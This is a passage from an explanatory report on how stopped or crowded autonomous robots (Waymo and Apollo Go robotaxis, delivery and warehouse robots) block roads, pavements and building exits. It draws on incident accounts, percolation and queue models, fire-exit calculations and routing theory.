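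In its January filing, Waymo asserted that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its rulemaking. But at the March hearing, Cooper said "we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and took responsibility for the poor communication with the city.

### Koopman, Riggs and Smith on the cause

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many robotaxis at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began, and he asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

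Waymo replied that the scale of the outage had created unusual conditions, that it had coordinated closely with the city throughout, and that most trips had finished before the cars parked or returned to their depots. Chinmay Jain, who manages product for the company's driving software, later told the supervisors that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. That may explain why Waymo waited, but not why it took almost an hour to act after the requests surged, since the number of requests measured the problem directly, regardless of PG&E's forecast. Koopman's advice fits the queue model well, because most of the damage in the example occurs within half an hour.

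William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, drew a different conclusion, telling the Chronicle that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been free to proceed without the extra human check. Waymo's blackout marking is a partial step toward this. Whether it is an improvement depends on how often an assistant would have told a car not to go, and how often the assistant would have been right. In one case cited in the report from Markey's office, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

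In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith asks what should count as a safe stop. Under SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation, a level 4 car is expected to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set minimum requirements for that condition, so that not every halt qualifies. If a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he argues, it might be more accurate to class it as level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over.

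A floor of this kind would help even when only one car stops, because it would push designers to make the car leave the lane. But it would not limit how many cars stop in the same street. On a street with no free kerb, a car might satisfy any reasonable floor and still block the last open lane.

Smith also noticed in the images from that Saturday that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing certain cars first, which is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each car as independent. Smith speculated that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could cause delays well beyond those caused by the staff shortage.

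Suppose an assistant tells a car that it may cross while another robotaxi is standing in its path. By the time the path clears, the answer is out of date, so the car has to request help again. If a third of all answers are wasted this way, each useful answer takes 1.5 minutes of an assistant's time. In the queue model, the threshold then drops from 330 cars to 230, and the number waiting rises from 470 to 570. More blocked cars would in turn lead to more wasted answers. An assistant who could see the whole junction might avoid this by starting with the car that has a clear way out. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that it had since created a form of triage for operational problems, but did not say whether it considers which cars are blocking others.

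### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, stopped across the Chinese city of Wuhan, this time without a power cut. The police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm of cars blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said 100 or more cars had stopped. A later commentary on the news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a range of 80 to 100. The police reported no injuries.

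Some cars stopped on ring roads and elevated sections, where passengers cannot easily get out and walk away. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) gives the account of one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road. A journey of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy passing traffic. Customer service did not answer calls for the first half-hour, and then a recorded voice in the car blamed a "network issue".

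Another passenger's car stopped just after turning a corner. The screen displayed a driving system fault and a notice that staff would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody had come after ten, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). This passenger used the emergency button to reach customer service within seconds, was told that the network had failed, and left on foot. A third passenger pressed the button several times and was cut off each time, then had to call more than 20 times to get through to the company.

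A safe stop on a city street is dangerous mainly because it blocks traffic, but on a fast road such as an elevated ring road, other drivers can crash into even one stopped car. Wang mentions videos of Apollo Go cars that had been hit from behind.

### The cause of the Wuhan stoppage

The police initially attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", a term too broad to identify the cause. On 2 April a city transport official promised to publish the results of an investigation. By early September Apollo Go had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily. 潮涌AI's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), a late November article on the service's slow return, reports no official finding either.

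Most outside experts suspect that the connection between the cars and the company's servers failed. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that this was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. Two articles on 凤凰网 are more definite, though neither cites an official finding. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) calls the event a failure of the cloud system, and *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and stopped under their minimal-risk rule. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) also considered a flaw in the algorithms possible, and thought that the designers of the safe stop might not have allowed for its effect on traffic when many cars stop together.

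The passengers' accounts mostly support a lost connection, which is the best explanation so far but still unproven. Two of them were told about a network fault. Lu's car moved off the main carriageway after its emergency system finally responded, which suggests it could still drive but lacked an instruction or permission. But this is one passenger's experience, and the screen in the second car showed a fault in the driving system itself.

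Apollo Go stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan on 1 April. China then suspended new permits for driverless cars nationwide (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). It had lifted the suspension by late July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). From early August, passengers could hail cars again in three Wuhan districts, mostly away from the busy centre. In November, local officials were still describing road tests in one of those districts to prepare for a phased commercial restart.

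### A lost connection and an overloaded help team

If the experts are right about Wuhan, the two stoppages need different remedies. In San Francisco the connection worked, and nearly every car moved again by itself. More assistants or fewer questions would have shortened the queue, and the rising number of requests gave Waymo a warning it could have acted on. When a control service fails, neither extra assistants nor an order to pull over can reach the cars, so any useful response must already be on board.

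The number of cars that stop during an outage depends on how they are designed to respond. One design lets a car keep driving after it loses its connection, until it meets something it cannot resolve alone. Another makes the car stop once the connection has been lost for a set time. Suppose 1,000 cars are on the road, each needs help once every 120 minutes on average, and the connection fails for ten minutes. By the end of the outage, about 80 cars will be standing still under the first design and all 1,000 under the second, unless the set time is longer than ten minutes.

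A drawback of the first rule is that nobody can check on a car or speak to its passengers during the outage. Several American companies told Markey's office that a car which cannot reach an assistant in time will usually pull over and wait. That is sensible for one car with room at the kerb, but a network fault can send every car a fleet has in a district looking for a place to stop in the same few minutes.

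The number of cars stopped in Wuhan does not show which rule Apollo Go used. Caixin Global puts the local fleet at more than 1,000, so the roughly 100 reported cars might be a tenth of it. But the police count covers cars that somebody noticed in the road, and others may have stopped at the kerb or already been parked. 王 (2026) reports in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* that a Chinese draft standard completed in June 2026 would require a car that loses its connection to respond using its own systems, for instance by stopping safely.

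In Wuhan, too, human help ran short once the cars had stopped. Passengers called customer service all at once, and one was expecting a crew within five minutes, but it did not come. Field crews work through their queue far more slowly than remote assistants do. If ten crews each needed 20 minutes to reach and move a car, they would need 200 minutes to move 100 cars. An operator can handle a sudden rise in requests for remote assistance by changing the software, but a car that will not move has to wait for someone to drive to it through traffic held up by the other stopped cars.

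## How stopped robots close streets, pavements and exits

A second stopped car can close a street that the first left passable, so the harm doesn't rise in proportion to the number of stopped machines. When enough streets or passages close, parts of a city or building are cut off from one another.

### The chance that stalled cars block a road

In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) calculated how many stalled cars it takes to close streets. They assumed hackers had disabled many connected cars at once, but the geometry is the same if robotaxis have all entered a safe stop.

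They first simulated traffic on a three-lane road, with standard rules for following other cars and changing lanes. After 100 seconds they froze a random selection of cars and let the others try to drive around them. Traffic either kept moving at a much lower rate or stopped completely, with almost nothing in between. It stopped completely in about 85 per cent of the runs, but that figure isn't a forecast, because the runs included cases where nearly every car was disabled. The outcome depended on the number of stalled cars per kilometre of lane and hardly at all on how much other traffic there was.

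A road appears to close when stalled cars happen to form a line across every lane, with no gap that another car can weave through. Physicists call it percolation when scattered pieces join up from one side to the other. The barrier exists from the moment the cars stop, unlike ordinary congestion, which builds slowly.

To weave between two stalled cars in neighbouring lanes, a driver needs their centres to be at least 14 metres apart along the road. Call this distance s. On a road of length L, two cars at random positions in neighbouring lanes are closer than s with probability

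p = (s/L)(2 − s/L)

If the road has ℓ lanes with n stalled cars in each, there are n^ℓ ways to pick one car from every lane, and each set blocks the road with probability p^(ℓ−1). The chance that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p^(ℓ−1))^(n^ℓ)

The formula treats the sets as independent, which is not quite true, but it matched the simulations closely. It also worked when Vivek and colleagues took the cars' positions from recordings of real traffic. For a road one kilometre long it gives these results:

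| Stalled cars in each lane | Two-lane road blocked | Three-lane road blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 36% | 5% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 8 | 84% | 33% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% |

On the two-lane road, doubling the number of stalled cars creates about four times as many pairs, so at first the risk rises roughly with the square of the number of stalled cars.

Robots from one fleet are unlikely to stop at random positions, since they gather where passengers are and respond to the same traffic-light outages. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), which lists recorded stopping incidents, describes about ten robotaxis that stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023. They stood close together in the traffic lanes of narrow streets and blocked access to part of the neighbourhood. According to the formula, ten cars would block a two-lane road about half the time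 if spread along a kilometre, and 97 per cent of the time if spread along 200 metres.

### How blocked streets divide a city

Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan. They calculated P for each street from its length and number of lanes, used P to mark each street at random as open or blocked, and counted the junctions still connected by open streets.

With fewer than about 10 stalled cars per kilometre of lane, only small areas of Manhattan were cut off from the rest. At about 13, the largest connected area had shrunk to a size comparable to the second largest, which the researchers took as the point where the street network breaks up. That density is about 10 per cent of what the lanes could hold, or about 30 per cent of the vehicles on the road in moderate traffic. Above 20 cars per kilometre, almost every street was blocked. Access to hospitals and fire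 stations also fell sharply once the network broke up, even though they are well spread across the city.

Robotaxi fleets are still far too small for this. In the model, 2,500 stalled cars left more than 95 per cent of Manhattan's streets open, and Waymo has about half that number in the whole San Francisco region. For now, the realistic danger is that stalled cars could close a district. In one run, 2,500 cars blocked over 70 per cent of the streets in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

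The model can overestimate or underestimate the chance of closure. The formula gives P = 1 for a single-lane road whenever n is above zero, so it predicts that every single-lane street closes as soon as any car in the city stalls. If such a street had an average of 0.1 stalled cars, the true chance of closure would be nearer 10 per cent.

Vivek and colleagues left junctions out of their model and estimated that this overlooks about one blocked junction among Manhattan's 10,000 or so. But they based the estimate on 15 stalled cars per kilometre of lane. At that density, a long two-lane road is almost certain to be blocked already, so the few extra metres at a junction add hardly any risk. With 6 cars per kilometre, the same calculation gives about 70 blocked junctions. Even this is probably too low for robotaxis, which in San Francisco were stopping at the junctions themselves, where one car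 can obstruct two streets.

### Queues that fill the next street

The Manhattan model also stops the clock at the moment the cars stall. Vivek (2020), in *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks*, added the queue that forms behind them. The simulated grid had 80 streets, each 200 metres long with room for 25 cars, and an average trip used five of them. If h streets are blocked at the start and N cars are queuing, the share of trips that can no longer finish is about

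1 − (1 − 5/80)^(h + N/25)

One blocked street stops 6 per cent of trips. The cars making those trips join the queue, and every 25 of them fill another street. When 250 cars are waiting, about half of trips are stopped. In the simulation, the jam kept spreading until it filled the grid.

Vivek modelled Boston's traffic using phone records of rush-hour journeys. About 10 per cent of the quickest routes passed through a single junction, and nearly 80 per cent used at least one of the busiest 5 per cent of junctions. In the model, after a blockage at the most important junctions, stationary cars filled half the city's road space within two to four hours. This is pessimistic, because the model assumes that drivers don't reroute and nobody clears the road. But it suggests that a crew moving several stopped robots should start with the busiest junction, even if a quieter street holds more of them.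 Fortune reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, San Francisco's head of emergency management, called the police and fire crews who had to do such work "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis.

Later studies support the emphasis on location. *Robustness assessment of urban road networks* (2025) found that a network as a whole suffers most when it loses junctions that lie on many shortest routes. Boeing (2024), in *Resilient by Design*, simulated more than 2.4 billion trips through over 8,000 urban areas after floods, earthquakes and targeted attacks. Street networks with more connections and fewer chokepoints were less vulnerable.

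Ordinary traffic can also bring a network closer to breaking up before any robot stops. *Quantifying Traffic Patterns with Percolation Theory* (2025) analysed measured traffic in Seoul, on a network of about 42,900 junctions. It removes roads in order, slowest first, to find when the free-flowing part of the network breaks up. That part begins to break up in the early morning, as people set off for work. The same number of stopped robots could therefore disrupt the network more at eight in the morning than at midnight.

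Most of these models treat a road as either open or closed. *Quantum percolation based dynamic propagation connectivity for critical-area identification in transport networks* (2026) identifies this as a general limitation of classical percolation methods. A robotaxi stopped in one of two lanes may halve a street's capacity without closing it. None of these studies tests the Manhattan figure of 13 cars per kilometre against a real stoppage, so it is best treated as a rough estimate.

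### Delivery robots on the pavement

A single stopped robot can block access to a pavement. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a powered wheelchair, was crossing a road when she found a Starship delivery robot standing on the kerb ramp, the short slope she needed to get off the road. "I found myself sitting in the street", she wrote, as quoted by the magazine Policy Options. The robots apparently waited on the ramps before crossing, according to FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*, and the university paused the tests.

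Girma (2020), a deafblind lawyer, describes a robot that stopped about 30 centimetres from her guide dog's nose and stayed there. She had hoped it would recognise a pedestrian and roll away. In Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), the man said a Serve Robotics machine blocked him wherever he moved and then cut across his path. Serve responded that it designs and tests its robots to navigate safely.

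Counts of such encounters are rare. Policy Options cites a five-day study at Northern Arizona University in 2021 that recorded 40 dangerous near-misses between robots and pedestrians and 60 moderate-risk encounters. The robots were to blame in most of them.

All three people met a single robot, so the risk from two robots is an inference from the widths people need. American accessibility guidelines reproduced by Corada specify at least 36 inches (91 centimetres) of clear width on walking surfaces, and 60 inches (152 centimetres) where wheelchairs pass each other. For public pavements, Corada's *Proposed Accessibility Guidelines for Pedestrian Facilities in the Public Right-of-Way* set a continuous minimum of 1.2 metres, or 1.5 metres on islands in the middle of a road. On a wider pavement, only part of the width has to comply. The U.S. Access Board (2023) issued the final version of these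 guidelines, but they become binding only when other federal agencies adopt them.

Suppose two robots, each 60 centimetres wide, are travelling in opposite directions on a 2-metre-wide pavement, one along the wall and the other along the kerb. Either one alone leaves 1.4 metres clear, which satisfies the 1.2-metre minimum. If a lost connection stops both as they pass, the gap between them is 80 centimetres, which is below even the 91-centimetre minimum. They could also block a wheelchair user if they stopped a short distance apart along the pavement, because the user needs room to turn between them.

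Before stopping to wait, a robot with working sensors could measure the space beside it and move on if there isn't enough room to pass. That would prevent many obstructions, but it wouldn't help if a shared fault halted two robots where they were. Someone on foot could step off the kerb and walk round them, but a wheelchair user might have to go back to the last ramp. It therefore takes fewer stopped robots to cut wheelchair users off from part of the pavement network than to cut off other pedestrians.

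Some operators already collect data that could warn people of obstructions. *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coco's delivery robots send information about pavement obstacles to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. A warning helps a pedestrian choose another route, if there is one.

### Exit widths and evacuation time

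Fire rules already allow for the loss of one exit. In England, the UK government's *Approved Document B volume 2 Buildings other than dwellings* (2019) recommends exit widths of at least 750 millimetres for up to 60 people, 850 for up to 110 and 1,050 for up to 220. For more than 220 people, it recommends 5 millimetres per person. Where a storey has several exits, designers must assume that fire has blocked the widest one and make the others wide enough for everyone.

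Take a room with 200 people and two doors, each 1.2 metres wide. Either door is wide enough alone, so the room meets the guidance. To estimate how fast people can leave, fire engineers assume that nobody uses the 15 centimetres next to each side of a doorway. Arnott, Spearpoint and colleagues (2022), in *Counterflow in Computational Evacuation Modelling*, give the standard flow as 1.3 people per second for each metre of the remaining width. Each door therefore passes

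1.3 × (1.2 − 0.3) = 1.17 people per second

Two doors let all 200 people through in 85 seconds, and one door takes 171 seconds. These times cover only passing through the doors, not reacting to the alarm or walking there.

A robot that partly blocks a door can cause a serious delay. If it leaves 70 centimetres clear and people keep the same distance from it as from a door frame, the usable width falls from 90 centimetres to 40. The robot blocks 42 per cent of the door's full width but cuts the flow by 56 per cent, to 0.52 people per second. Emptying the room then takes at least 118 seconds.

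The designers of a room with two doors allow for fire blocking one of them. If a robot has stopped in one doorway and a fire is near the other, nobody can get out. Two robots, one in each doorway, would also trap everyone, although either alone would only have slowed people down.

Real exits may be slower than the formula predicts. Arnott and colleagues sent about 90 people through a doorway 1.72 metres wide. The formula predicted 1.85 people per second, but they measured 1.56 in one trial and 1.79 in another. If flow through the single door in the example fell short by the same proportion as in the slower trial, getting everyone out would take about 200 seconds instead of 171. Gwynne, Kratchman and colleagues (2009) argue in *Questioning the Linear Relationship Between Doorway Width and Achievable Flow Rate* that engineers should also consider how a door opens and how people behave when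 they reach it.

People who find a door blocked and turn back will meet others still heading for it. In the trials by Arnott and colleagues, when two groups went through the doorway in opposite directions, about one person per second got through in each direction, about 40 per cent less than when everyone went the same way.

eCFR's *Maintenance, safeguards, and operational features for exit routes* prohibits placing materials or equipment in an exit route in American workplaces, even temporarily. According to OSHA's *Evacuation Plans and Procedures eTool*, the route includes the way to the exit and the way from it to the street or another open space. It can therefore include a warehouse aisle, or the ground outside a restaurant door where a delivery robot waits for an order.

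### What robots do when the fire alarm sounds

Manufacturers' documents describe two opposite responses. Magazino's *How to use the fire alarm in ARC* covers the company's TORU warehouse robots. When a user presses the fire alarm button in the control software, every TORU in the zone finishes handling its current item, stops, and then releases its drive brakes so that people can push it out of the way.

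The button is not connected to the building's fire alarm, so someone has to remember to press it. Only some versions of the software include the function, and it is off by default. A robot also enters this mode by itself if it loses its network connection for several minutes, which is useful if the fire damages the network. Afterwards, staff must clear an error on each robot separately.

The other response is to drive away. Mobile Industrial Robots' *Ensure safe and automated emergency evacuations* describes a module from a partner company that receives a fire alarm signal and makes the robots leave predefined zones. The module works through the fleet manager, over a cable or Wi-Fi. Mobile Industrial Robots accepts no responsibility for the product, but the manual for its own fleet software, *MiRFleet Betriebsanleitung*, also has a section on evacuation zones. KUKA advertises an interface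 that can link its fleet manager to fire alarm systems.

Hospitals and care homes need clear doorways as well as clear corridors, because staff often move patients or residents through fire doors into the next protected part of the same floor instead of taking them outside. A robot that stopped in one of those doorways would obstruct beds and could keep the door from closing against smoke. It may also be unable to drive away, because the alarm can release doors that are normally held open, blocking its route. A delivery robot on the pavement wouldn't normally receive the alarm from a building it was passing.

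None of these documents describes robots delaying an evacuation. The hazard in buildings is inferred from how the robots work and from the exit calculations.

### Stopping at once or clearing the route

An immediate stop keeps heavy machines from moving through smoke among frightened people, but it leaves each robot wherever it was when the alarm sounded. If each of two doors has a robot crossing in front of it 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other door, stopped robots will obstruct at least one door in about one alarm in ten, and both in one in 400. Releasing the brakes helps people push a light robot aside, but may not be enough for one carrying a loaded shelving unit.

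A robot needs time and empty floor to clear the route. If its refuge is 30 metres away, it takes 20 seconds to get there at 1.5 metres per second, but at that speed it needs about 3 metres of clear floor ahead, according to the earlier stopping calculation. At half a metre per second it needs only 1 metre of clear floor, but the trip takes a minute. Once people fill the aisle, its safety layer will stop it at either speed. The robot has the best chance to move in the first few seconds after the alarm, before people leave their places. If many robots then head for the same refuge, they can also block one another.

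A robot could combine the two responses by leaving an exit route while the route is empty and stopping with its brakes released as soon as people come near. It would have to make this decision on board, because a fire can cut its connection to the fleet manager. Fewer robots would have to move if they were kept from waiting near exits.

Smaller emergencies may not require stopping the whole fleet. European standards require an emergency stop function on every driverless industrial truck, and in practice one broken robot or fallen object can halt an entire fleet, according to *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen, 2026). The paper proposes closing off a "dead zone" around the problem while the other robots keep working. In simulations with 15 robots on a grid, the fleet finished about 210 jobs with a dead zone, compared with about 50 when an emergency stop halted every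 robot partway through. However, any robot whose route led into the dead zone drove in and stayed there.

Ogorelysheva and colleagues also tested a version in which approaching robots drive round the zone. They proved that this causes no collisions if the robots always keep a minimum distance apart. For the smallest zone, a single grid square, that distance was 17 squares, which left room for only five or six robots on the floor. When they reduced the distance to about four squares, robots collided in 3 per cent of the runs with 25 robots.

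The simulation contains no people, and a robot already inside the dead zone has to stay there. This rule makes sense for a spill or a faulty machine, because the robot may be contaminated or out of control. But if the zone includes a fire exit, the rule keeps the robot in the way of people trying to leave.

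## Too many robots sent to one place

Robots in perfect working order can also jam a street if too many of them are sent there. The fleet manager usually chooses each robot's destination and route by comparing scores that combine factors such as travel time, energy use and passenger waiting time. Robots with the same map, demand forecast and scoring formula tend to be given the same destination and route.

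### Why identical software fills one street

Suppose 50 robotaxis must get round a closed road. There are two detours, each with room for 30 cars, and one is ten seconds shorter. If every car looks for its own quickest route on the same map, all 50 take the shorter detour, which is 20 more than it can hold. If each car chose by coin toss instead, they would overfill one of the detours only about one time in eight. Human drivers differ in what they know and prefer, which spreads them out a little, but they lose some of that variety when they all follow the same navigation app.

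Live traffic data helps only if it arrives before the cars commit to a route. If the map updates every five minutes, every car that sets out between updates takes the same detour because the map still shows it as empty. The next update shows that detour full, so the next group of cars all take a second one, and the traffic can swing back and forth between the two. A fleet manager can avoid this by counting cars as traffic on a street as soon as it sends them there.

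Some residents' complaints fit this pattern. Slashdot's *Desperate to Stop Waymo's Dead-End Detours* describes a San Francisco resident who put out cones to keep Waymo cars from entering a dead-end street. People elsewhere in the city replied that the cars kept getting stuck in their dead ends too, and one said this had gone on for more than a year. These comments are unverified, and a map error could also send car after car into the same street.

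### When each car's best route is slow for all

Even with perfect traffic data, cars that each choose their own quickest route can end up with a bad result. The economist Arthur Pigou described this problem in 1920. In a version with robotaxis, 100 cars leave an event by either of two roads. The wide road always takes 20 minutes. The short street takes x/5 minutes when x cars use it, so 2 minutes with 10 cars and 20 minutes with all 100.

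The short street is never slower than the wide road, so every car takes it and every trip takes 20 minutes. If half the cars took the wide road instead, their trips would still take 20 minutes, but the other 50 would take only 10. The average would fall to 15, and nobody would be worse off. The cars don't split up this way on their own because each car's choice of route doesn't account for the delay it causes others. An extra car in the short street adds 12 seconds to the trip of every other car there, or about 20 minutes in total when 100 cars are using the street.

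A manager that routes all 100 cars can impose the even split. But a robotaxi operator usually controls only some of the traffic, and then the result depends on whose time the operator tries to save. In the last two rows of the table, 30 of the cars are robotaxis and the other 70 have human drivers who each take the quickest road.

| Who chooses the routes | Cars in the short street | Minutes in the short street | Average minutes for all 100 |
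|---|---|---|---|
| Each car for itself | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| One manager for all 100 | 50 | 10 | 15 |
| A manager of 30, to save its own cars' time | 85 | 17 | 17.5 |
| A manager of 30, to save everyone's time | 70 | 14 | 15.8 |

The operator has little commercial reason to choose the last row. Its own passengers' trips would all take 20 minutes, compared with an average of 18.5 in the row above, and only people in other cars would benefit.

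Central routing therefore removes the problem when the manager controls most of the traffic, knows how quickly each road slows down, and accounts for the delay each car causes others. Some passengers also have to accept slower trips than their neighbors, although the cars could take turns using the slower routes. If demand exceeds the capacity of all the roads together, the manager also has to send fewer cars or spread them out over time.

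### The Presidio after the fireworks

San Francisco's roads could not carry all the traffic on 4 July 2026. More than 100,000 people came to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). The bridge was closed, and the Presidio, the park at its southern end, has few roads in or out. Mayor Lurie had encouraged people to walk, cycle, or use public transport or ride-hailing.

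Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic. One witness counted about 20, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). KQED published a photograph captioned as showing more than 30 in the show's only parking area, where they blocked parking for hours. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a line of stalled Waymo cars also blocked Edie Road, which leads to a roundabout. Waymo told KQED that many of its cars drove away once the congestion cleared, but that others ran out of charge while idling and needed a tow. It declined to say how many.

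Most of these cars had probably broken no laws up to that point. They had driven on open public roads to pick up or drop off passengers, and they waited because the traffic ahead had stopped. Together they took up road space that buses and other cars needed. In a letter to the state's transport secretary, quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), Lurie wrote that the cars "became immobilized in travel lanes" and that the gridlock trapped public transport shuttles.

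At the end of an event, a taxi of any kind puts more strain on a narrow entrance than a private car does. If 200 groups leave by taxi instead of in their own parked cars, the entrance has to handle 200 cars coming in as well as 200 going out, unless the taxis were already waiting inside. Picking people up a short walk beyond the entrance would avoid both trips.

A minimum charge for each car may not prevent flat batteries in a jam, because the charge a car needs depends on how long the jam lasts. A car with 9 kilowatt-hours left that uses 3 kilowatts for its computers, sensors and air conditioning can stand still for three hours, which is plenty on a normal evening. An onboard rule to leave when the charge runs low is useless once other cars have boxed the car in, so the fleet manager would have to allow for the jam before sending it. Afterwards, many nearly empty cars may need to charge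 at the same time, which strains the power supply.

Waymo's staff and local authorities, mainly the fire department, took several hours to get the cars out of the way, according to Trock (2026) in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service, and Philip Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a lost connection or a shortage of remote assistants can leave cars stranded. Lurie's letter also cited reports that the manual overrides meant for emergency crews had not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

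It is unclear how much of the gridlock Waymo caused. Uber, a competitor, blamed Waymo in an email to the city's supervisors. Uber reported that at 9 pm, 66 per cent of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or less, about twice the share on a busy air show day the previous October. The figure doesn't show what caused the slow traffic. Barmann reports that Rafael Mandelman, president of the Board of Supervisors, wanted regulators to consider banning Waymo's cars during major events, but described the stalled cars as only one part of a "stew of bad things". With over 100,000 people trying to leave, there would have been long delays even without robotaxis. The blocked connecting road is the clearest sign that the robotaxis made the delays worse.

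For Fleet Week in October, the city kept Waymo and Zoox out of the whole Presidio and large parts of the Marina District and the Embarcadero. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week* (2026) reports that officials based this on lessons from July, and that they already did the same for other large events, such as the Outside Lands music festival. An exclusion zone is a density cap of zero cars. It is easy to check, but it takes away rides from people who cannot walk far or who work late. Bryant Walker Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that such restrictions might be acceptable in the short term but not permanently, because a hospital's emergency staff still have to get to work.

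### Cars waiting in Westchester

Robotaxis also need somewhere to wait between trips. In May 2026, Waymo cars began parking outside Chuck Hudson's home in Westchester, a Los Angeles neighbourhood near the airport. He estimated that they came six to twelve times a day, sometimes at one or two in the morning, with headlights shining through his windows and reversing alarms audible in his bedroom. His security camera recorded several cars trying to park in the same space, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026).

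Waymo said its cars park between trips to reduce congestion, save energy and reach riders faster. This makes sense for each car, which would otherwise drive around empty or return to a distant depot. But a free kerb near likely customers suits other idle cars for the same reasons, so too many can end up parking there. Travellers looking for free airport parking were already using the same streets, and another resident complained that the robotaxis left even less room.

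Whether the cars were parked legally is disputed. The streets have signs prohibiting airport parking, and Traci Park, who represents the area on the city council, said the practice broke city law. If she is right, each car broke a rule it could have followed on its own. But the repeated disturbance would remain even if every stop were legal.

Hudson's problem would also be easy to miss in a count of parked cars. If twelve cars a day each stayed for half an hour, the average number outside Hudson's house over the day would be 0.25. One resident said the cars didn't bother her because they were usually "in and out". To notice the problem, an operator would have to track how often and at what hours its cars returned to the same few metres of kerb.

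After Hudson complained, Waymo stopped using his block, but he said nearby streets were still affected. One would expect this if the software merely removed one location from its list and moved on to the next best. Park later said that Waymo had agreed to stop staging cars anywhere in Westchester.

### Twenty-three cars behind one van

In November 2026, a driver filmed a line of Waymo cars behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, counts 23 cars. The van had apparently parked in a traffic lane, and a double solid line kept the robotaxis from passing. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because it is based on a single video that does not show what the cars' software decided.

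If this account is correct, every robotaxi was obeying the road markings, and the van that caused the queue may well have been breaking the law. At eight metres per car, 23 cars take up 184 metres, enough to fill most of a city block and perhaps reach the junction behind it.

An obstacle like this can hold up robots while other traffic gets through. Suppose ten cars a minute enter the street, one of them a robotaxi, and human drivers cross the line to get past. After 23 minutes, 207 human drivers have gone by and 23 robotaxis are waiting. Even a fleet that makes up a small share of the traffic could form a long queue almost entirely of its own cars. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, described a similar problem to KQED, saying that when the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, the rest get stuck too.

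Allowing the cars to cross the line when the way is clear would free them, but it would also let software decide when to break a traffic rule. A safer option is for the fleet manager to send the other cars by another street once two or three have stood still behind the same van for a few minutes. It can do this using only the cars' positions, without knowing the reason for the delay.

### Orders placed to bring cars together

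Customers can also cause crowding on purpose with only ordinary orders. On 1 September 2022, attackers sent several dozen drivers of the Russian service Yandex Taxi to the Fili district of Moscow, causing a traffic jam. The company confirmed the attack and said it had fixed the problem in about an hour, according to Carscoops. People claiming to belong to the hacker group Anonymous took responsibility. The taxis had human drivers, so the weakness was in the dispatch system, not in automated driving. Human drivers can at least phone one another, refuse the job or turn round when they see the queue.

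In San Francisco, a software engineer named Riley Walz gathered 50 people at a long dead-end street at dusk for a prank, and all of them ordered a Waymo at the same time. They didn't take the rides, and Waymo charged each of them a five-dollar fee. The cars then had to leave by the street's only exit. The prank took place in July 2025, and Walz made it public that October, according to SFist's *50 Waymos sent to dead end SF street in pranksters DDoS attack* (2025).

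Waymo responded by switching off its service in the immediate area (Bedigan, *Road to nowhere*, 2025) until the next morning (Fortune, *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos*, 2026). This stopped more cars from arriving, but it also left genuine customers nearby without rides for the night.

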